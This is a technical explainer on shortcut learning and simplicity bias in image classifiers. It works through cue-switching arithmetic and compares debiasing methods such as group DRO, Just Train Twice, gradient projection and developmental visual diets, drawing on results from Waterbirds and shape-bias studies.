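Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right for 90% of images, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. If the colour rule gives its answer a probability of 90%, encoding a label takes 0.15 bits when the rule is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, an average of 0.469 bits. Without a rule, each label takes 1 bit.

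| Labelled images | No rule | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **100** | 147 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **569** | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,445 | **1,000** |

Colour becomes the best option at about 190 images, and shape replaces it at about 1,900. If colour were right for 99% of images, shape would not replace it until about 11,000. If colour were always right, shape would never replace it, as in the two-cue model.

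The same reasoning shows how more data can hurt. Suppose that some labels are wrong, so the shape rule is right for only 85% of images and encoding each label with that rule takes 0.61 bits. The images come equally from two sources, and a colour that indicates one class at the first source indicates the other class at the second, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. But each image also has a watermark that identifies its source, so a network that memorises the watermarks can use colour to predict every training label. Suppose this rule takes 6,000 bits to describe.

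| Labelled images | No rule | Shape | Watermark and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **1,000** | 1,610 | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | **4,049** | 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 13,197 | **6,000** |

The network should rely on shape only when it is trained on between about 2,600 and 8,200 images. With more images, it should switch to the watermark and colour, which would improve its predictions for the two sources in the training data but could make it fail on images from a third.

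Marty and colleagues tested both situations with coloured handwritten digits. In the second, the watermark was a column of black and white pixels with 50 possible patterns for each source. To estimate the length of a rule, they trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one cue was informative. They then added up how many more bits these partly trained networks needed than the final network to predict new labels. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

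They used these lengths to predict how many images the network would need before it switched cues. To find the actual switch, they scrambled one cue at a time and compared how much accuracy fell. The predicted and observed numbers of images had a correlation of 0.976 across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

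The predictions start from how quickly the same kind of network learns each cue alone. These measurements can predict which cue the network will rely on when both are present, but they don't explain why it needs more examples to learn digits than colours. The experiments also used only small fully connected networks trained with a variant of Adam. The researchers suggest that pretraining makes a complex rule easier to learn because the network already contains part of it. This fits the finding that ImageNet pretraining supplied most of the useful features for Waterbirds.

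### Why simplicity bias is also useful

Simplicity bias is a leading explanation of why large networks generalise at all. Suppose the training set for the network with seven binary inputs gives the answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit those answers, and a learner that chose among them at random would be right on average for only half of the other inputs, which is no better than guessing.

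The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proposes that networks generalise because each extra bit of complexity halves their preference for a function, which cancels this growth. This bias towards simplicity helps when the true rule is simple, as many real ones seem to be. The paper adds that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find, and leaves open whether SGD contributes useful biases of its own.

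Dragutinović and colleagues give an example of what a network can lose without this bias. Their linear network had seven outputs and seven input sources, which represented the same four numbers in different ways. They trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. With SGD, it learned a shared representation and answered correctly for the other 35. With a simplified version of Muon, it learned the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the new ones. In a similar test of a small transformer, SGD generalised better than Muon, but this advantage disappeared when they added layer normalisation or changed the loss function.

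Some tasks require a more complex rule than standard networks favour. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers, divide the total by *M* and decide whether the remainder was at most *M*/2. With a smaller *M*, the answer alternates more often as the total rises. ReLU networks learned the rule for *M* = 10, but for *M* = 7 and *M* = 4 they fit the training examples and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned the rule for all three values of *M* when the researchers tuned α.

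*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that learns an activation function to suit each task. On several tasks, the best function favoured more complex rules than ReLU does. For image classification, however, the best learned functions were almost identical to ReLU and its close relative GELU. This suggests that removing the preference for simple functions to prevent shortcuts would lower the accuracy of image classifiers. It doesn't show that ReLU networks use the intended cue, because a network can score well on an ordinary image test by using a shortcut.

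### Dividing the responsibility

The training images have the largest measured effect on the texture preference of ImageNet networks. Altering the images and training for longer raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, and using stylised images raised it to 81%. With standard random crops, shape bias ranged from 11.2% to 28.2% across the four architectures in the cropping experiment. ResNet-50's shape bias varied from 14.4% to 37.0% with the training objective, but some of that difference came from the image alterations. The optimiser's effect is less certain because the experiments with Muon used only small tasks.

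When colour and shape predict the label equally well, as in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, the labels give the network no reason to prefer colour, so the preference has to come from the architecture, the optimiser and how prominently the images display each cue. The architecture probably contributes a large part. Even with random weights, ReLU networks favour simple functions, and Teney and colleagues shifted reliance from colour to digits by changing the activation function. The optimiser can determine which cue the network uses when the cues are similar in strength.

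Gradient descent has a larger role in how training proceeds. It accounts for three effects that have no equivalent in random sampling: the order in which a network learns cues, the loss of training signal for the second cue, and the slow correction of a shortcut that has exceptions.

Giving each factor a percentage would be misleading because the effect of each depends on the others. For example, replacing SGD with Muon reduced reliance on a bright pixel but increased reliance on a dim one, so the optimiser's effect depends on the data. The measured ranges also depend on which alternatives researchers tried, and none of these studies varied all three factors on the same task. The evidence that data matters most on ImageNet is fairly strong for shape bias as measured by the cue-conflict test, but weaker for the use of global shape, because training on stylised images hardly changed the scores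 on visual anagrams.

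## Training that reduces reliance on shortcuts

Only about 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a bird against a mismatched background, so an obvious remedy is to give those images more weight in training. Other methods block the solution the network finds first, change the images, or add information the labels lack.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

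min over weights *w* of [ max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*) ]

Suppose the loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on every other group. Waterbirds on land are about 1.2% of the images, so the average loss is only 0.12, but group DRO minimises the highest group loss, which here is 2.0. The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Every image needs a group label during training, though not at test time, so someone has to identify the shortcut and record it for each training image.

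These labels were not enough by themselves. Sagawa and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy under three training settings:

| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | Celebrity photographs, ordinary | Celebrity photographs, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

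With standard settings, the network eventually fits every training image, so no group has much loss left for group DRO to reduce. A penalty 10,000 times the usual size prevents this on Waterbirds. Ordinary training then loses accuracy on the smallest group and classifies only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. This fits the earlier account of memorisation, since the penalty makes the exceptions harder to memorise and the group weights increase the loss from getting them wrong.

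Models still generalise worse on small groups. With group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a tunable constant. This adds about eight times as much to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land as for the group of roughly 3,500 landbirds on land.

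Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, guesses the minority group instead of asking for it:

1. Train an ordinary network for a short time.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network with those images repeated, so that they have more influence.

The method depends on the network learning the shortcut first. Sagawa and colleagues' briefly trained network classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly. If that group was waterbirds on land, the network misclassified about 52 of the 56 images. But its errors can also include mislabelled and unclear pictures, which the second network then sees more often. Designers still use a validation set with group labels to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first network.

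### A comparison from 2026

Fazla and Hashemi compared these methods with one of their own, which uses no group labels at all. It trains two networks to find a small set of useful images:

1. The first network learns the shortcut. After each pass through the data, an image's weight becomes e^(−loss / median loss), so images that are already easy count for more. An image with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with ten times the median gets 0.00005.
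2. The second network learns what the first one missed. Its training adds the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to its own outputs. If the first network gives the correct class 95%, the image starts with a weight of 0.05 in the second network's gradient. If it gives the correct class 5%, the weight is 0.95.
3. Each image gets two scores, its average loss in each network. The method takes images that were hard for the first network and, if there is room, fills up with others chosen by their second score.
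4. An ordinary network trains on the selected images, which make up a tenth of the dataset.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label in 99.5% of training images.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced by class | None | 81.2% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary training, balanced by group | Training and validation | 90.0% | 81.5% |
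| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 58.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 74.2% |
| Fazla and Hashemi | None | 91.9% | 83.4% |

The ranking on Waterbirds means little because Fazla and Hashemi copied many of the figures from other papers and the best three differ by less than a point. Differences in the baseline matter more. Ordinary training scored 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' study, 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues', and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's, where the training also balanced waterbirds against landbirds. Class balancing and other changes to ordinary training can therefore produce much of the apparent progress since 2019.

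The methods differed more on the coloured digits, where balancing the groups added 25 points over class balancing. Group DRO barely improved on class balancing there, even though it used every group label. Balancing by group, the simpler method, also beat group DRO on the study's two other datasets. On Waterbirds, a random tenth of the images, balanced by group, was enough to reach 92.7%.

Fazla and Hashemi's method needs no labels because it assumes that the easier cue is the shortcut. That assumption can be wrong. In Lim and colleagues' experiment with dark cats, a network pretrained on ImageNet learned to recognise the animal more easily than the colour. If the method's first network did the same, it would learn the intended cue, and the method would then favour images that seem to contradict that cue, including mislabelled ones.

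### Forcing a second solution

Reweighting can't help if no training image contradicts the shortcut, so some methods instead train several networks that must disagree. Suppose every cup in the training set is red and every ball is blue, but the designer also has unlabelled pictures of blue cups and red balls. If the first network classifies by colour, a second can classify by shape, which still fits the training set but gives different answers on the unlabelled pictures. Yunis (2026) points out in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that such methods need information about the test conditions, which a designer may not have.

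Yunis's alternative uses only the training data. It relies on the fact that any weight matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts, σ*uv*ᵀ. Here *v* is a pattern in the layer's input, *u* is the layer's response to it, and σ, the singular value, is the strength of that response. The method assumes that the strongest patterns are the most important features the network has learned, and stops the next network from using them:

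1. Train a network until it converges.
2. In every layer, store the three input patterns *v* with the largest singular values.
3. Start again from new weights. At each step, remove the stored patterns from the gradient *G*, using *G*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ), where the columns of *V* are the stored patterns and *I* is the identity matrix. Remove them from the weights in the same way.
4. Add the new network's strongest patterns to the list and repeat.

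If a layer has two inputs and the stored pattern is (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The layer can no longer learn to respond to the first input.

The test case was Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a car or truck, where each half predicts the label perfectly. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network, then replaced one half of each test image with that half from the other class. In the first rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly all images, and swapping the vehicles changed nothing. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images, and swapping the digits on fewer than half. Switching to the Muon optimiser instead did not make the network use the vehicles.

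With this change, error on ordinary test images rose from round to round. The first layer's patterns suggest why. They first detected whole digits, then finer and finer curves, and included the vehicles only once most of the digits' signal was blocked, so the networks seem to have used the vehicles as a last resort. The networks didn't learn the vehicles very well, since linear probes told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in late ones. The method also can't avoid blocking an intended cue that is among the strongest patterns.

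The method gave almost no benefit on larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18s on small ImageNet pictures, combined their features and used a linear probe to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Networks trained with blocked patterns reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A new network can satisfy the restriction by learning the same features in a rearranged form. Penalising networks for treating the same pairs of images as similar worked better, reaching 35.7%, but a similar penalty didn't improve language models. The CIFAR-100 test measures how useful the features are for a new task, so a higher score doesn't show that the networks depend less on shortcuts.

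### Training on an infant's view

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether networks benefit from starting the same way. From published measurements of human vision between birth and the age of 25, they derived three curves and used them to alter the training images:

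- **Acuity.** A Gaussian blur stands in for poor focus. In an image 224 pixels wide, its standard deviation falls from about 9 pixels at a newborn's acuity to 0.3 at normal adult acuity.
- **Contrast.** The program splits each image into waves of different frequencies and deletes the weak ones. In one setting, a newborn's image loses every wave with less than about a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest. The threshold falls with age.
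- **Colour.** Each image is a blend of a greyscale and a full-colour version, and the share of colour rises with age.

All the networks trained for 300 passes through the data, but they aged at different speeds. The researchers chose three schedules after trying many settings on a small dataset, then applied them unchanged to others. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories:

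| Schedule | Passes to reach age 25 | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 34% |
| Fast | 75 | 70% |
| Medium | 150 | 83% |
| Slow | 300 | 90% |

The fast schedule raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the medium one lowered it by 4.3 points. Shape bias also rose on ImageNet and in eight other architectures, including vision transformers. The shape-bias scores come from the 2018 study's cue-conflict images, but each is the median of the 16 categories, so they are not directly comparable with that study's overall percentages.

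Contrast had the largest effect in this experiment. Shape bias was 85% with all three components, 73% with contrast alone, 41% with acuity alone, and 44% with acuity and colour. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap between the networks with and without contrast is large. Lu and colleagues explain that blur removes only fine detail, leaving weak coarse waves that can still belong to a texture. The strong waves that survive the contrast threshold mainly carry an object's overall structure. Networks that saw the same alterations in random order, rather than in stages, had a lower shape bias.

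The training also made networks more robust. Under the most severe distortions, a network trained on the medium schedule was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as heavy compression. When images were altered to mislead the network, accuracy under the strongest attack method rose from 11% to 39%, though the alterations were tiny, at most 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also trained networks adversarially, some of them to resist changes 16 times as large. These networks did well against attacks of this type, but less well against some kinds of random noise.

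A model can have a high shape bias without using global shape much, so the researchers added a different test, IllusionBench. Each of its 6,874 images shows a scene, such as a forest or a city, whose parts together form the shape of an object, such as a teapot. Shape recall is the share of images for which a model names the hidden object.

| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
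| ResNet-50, stylised images | 14.3% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50, fast schedule | 16.4% |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L) | 17.1% |
| ResNet-50, slow schedule | 36.2% |

The slow schedule clearly had an effect that stylised training did not, but the fast schedule, which did not reduce accuracy on ecoset, brought the ResNet-50 only to about the level of CLIP. The tests also did not include a dataset with a planted shortcut, such as Waterbirds. Blur and low contrast affect the object as well as the background, while Hermann and colleagues found that blurring only the background made networks rely on it less. It is therefore an open question whether a developmental schedule reduces reliance on backgrounds in general.

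### Imposing shape from outside

A network can also learn to favour outlines from a camera that mostly records edges. An event camera registers only changes in brightness, so a plain surface produces no signal. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used a network trained on event data as a teacher for an ordinary ResNet-34. The student learned from photographs, but part of its loss measured how far its class probabilities were from the teacher's for the same picture.

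The student gave many more shape answers on cue-conflict images than the ordinary network did, and it depended less on colour. Converting photographs to greyscale lowered the student's accuracy from 69.7% to 64.6%, while the ordinary network's fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. On unaltered photographs, however, the student was about four points less accurate. Shuffling pieces of the image hurt the student more than the ordinary network, which also suggests that it relied more on shape.

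A stronger preference for shape can be harmful when texture is the better cue. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ImageNet-trained network with two versions that combine information from more widely spaced positions. One had wider filters from the start of its training. The other was the ordinary network with only its pooling steps widened afterwards. The researchers retrained just the last layer for each task:

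| Task | Ordinary | Wider filters | Wider pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% | 58.7% |

The gains on shapes were a few points at most, while the losses on dog breeds, where texture matters more, were 26.5 and 12.8 points. Wider pooling may also have lowered accuracy because the later layers received inputs unlike those they had learned from. Sawada and colleagues suggest first smoothing away the fine texture in a dataset's images and checking how much the images change. They recommend wider pooling only if the images change little, although it still lowered accuracy on the sketches, which changed least.

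### Scale, captions and prompts

Some of the highest shape biases come from models that were not designed to favour shape. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for their largest model on the cue-conflict images. The model's size and its very large set of training images could each have contributed, but this result does not show how much either did.

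In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned image generators into classifiers. To classify an image with a diffusion model, they added noise to the image, tried captions naming different objects, such as a cat or an elephant, and chose the caption that helped the model remove the noise most accurately. One such model, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%, higher than that of any of Lu and colleagues' networks. This is also a cue-conflict score, so it has the weaknesses described earlier.

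In vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, the wording of the question also affects shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, moved shape bias on cue-conflict images between 49% and 72% by changing the prompt, without further training. Such a model must therefore have access to both shape and texture, and the prompt affects which one determines the answer.

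The wording of the prompt also makes scores harder to compare. On IllusionBench, Lu and colleagues report a shape recall of 15.2% for GPT-4o, 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12.5% for Llama 4 Scout, all since replaced by newer models. They write in the main text that they told the models to look for the hidden shape, but the prompt printed in their methods section is only an instruction to choose the best of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A model that answered with the scene was following that instruction, so the scores are weak evidence of whether these models could find the shape if asked.

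Language can also help to train a network that only ever sees images. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of doing this, both with a language model whose weights stay fixed:

- **Explicit guidance** needs a written description of each class. The language model turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, and an extra loss pushes the network to treat two images as similar when the descriptions of their classes are similar.
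- **Implicit guidance** needs no descriptions. It inserts a block of the language model between the image network and its final classifier, so every image passes through it.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | TinyImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5% | 40.8% | 58.7% |
| Explicit guidance | 18.2% | 47.6% | 65.6% |
| Implicit guidance | 20.2% | 46.1% | 60.0% |

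The guided networks did resist shortcuts better, as Gowda and colleagues report, but both still misclassified about four out of five waterbirds on land. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 does far better with ordinary training. The researchers also changed the optimiser for implicit guidance, so the language block may not account for all of the improvement. Both methods shifted answers towards shape on cue-conflict images that the researchers made from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. These are not the 2018 cue-conflict images, so the scores should not be compared.

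The limited effect of explicit guidance on Waterbirds is unsurprising. With two classes, the descriptions add only one fact, how similar a waterbird is to a landbird. The extra loss rewards the network for giving all waterbirds similar features, and for 95% of the training images it can do that by using the water in the background.

### When nobody has named the shortcut

If a training set contains only red cups and blue balls, a designer who wants a network to sort objects by shape and one who wants it to sort them by colour would give the images the same labels. A training method that uses only these labelled images receives the same data in both cases, so if it produces a shape classifier for the first designer, it fails the second. Better optimisation or more images of the same kind cannot change this.

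When a shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the training set, a method needs another source of information to avoid relying on it. Group DRO uses group labels, but these don't help on their own because the minority groups, which would contain the exceptions to the shortcut, are empty. Just Train Twice fails for the same reason, since a first network that classifies by colour makes no informative mistakes. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, also needs exceptions. Methods based on disagreement can work without exceptions in the training set, but they need unlabelled images in which the cues conflict, and someone still has to choose between the resulting networks.

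Yunis's method and the developmental visual diet rely on assumptions instead of that information. Yunis assumes that useful cues remain after the strongest ones have been blocked, and the visual diet is based on the assumption that what infants see is a good guide to what the network should learn. The second assumption is reasonable for everyday objects. But Burgert and colleagues found that networks need colour for stained blood cells, so months of simulated colour blindness could be a poor start there.

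One blue cup labelled "cup" would in principle distinguish the two designers' aims, but in practice the designer would need enough blue cups and red balls to keep the network from memorising them. The designer also has to suspect that colour is the problem before setting out to collect these examples.
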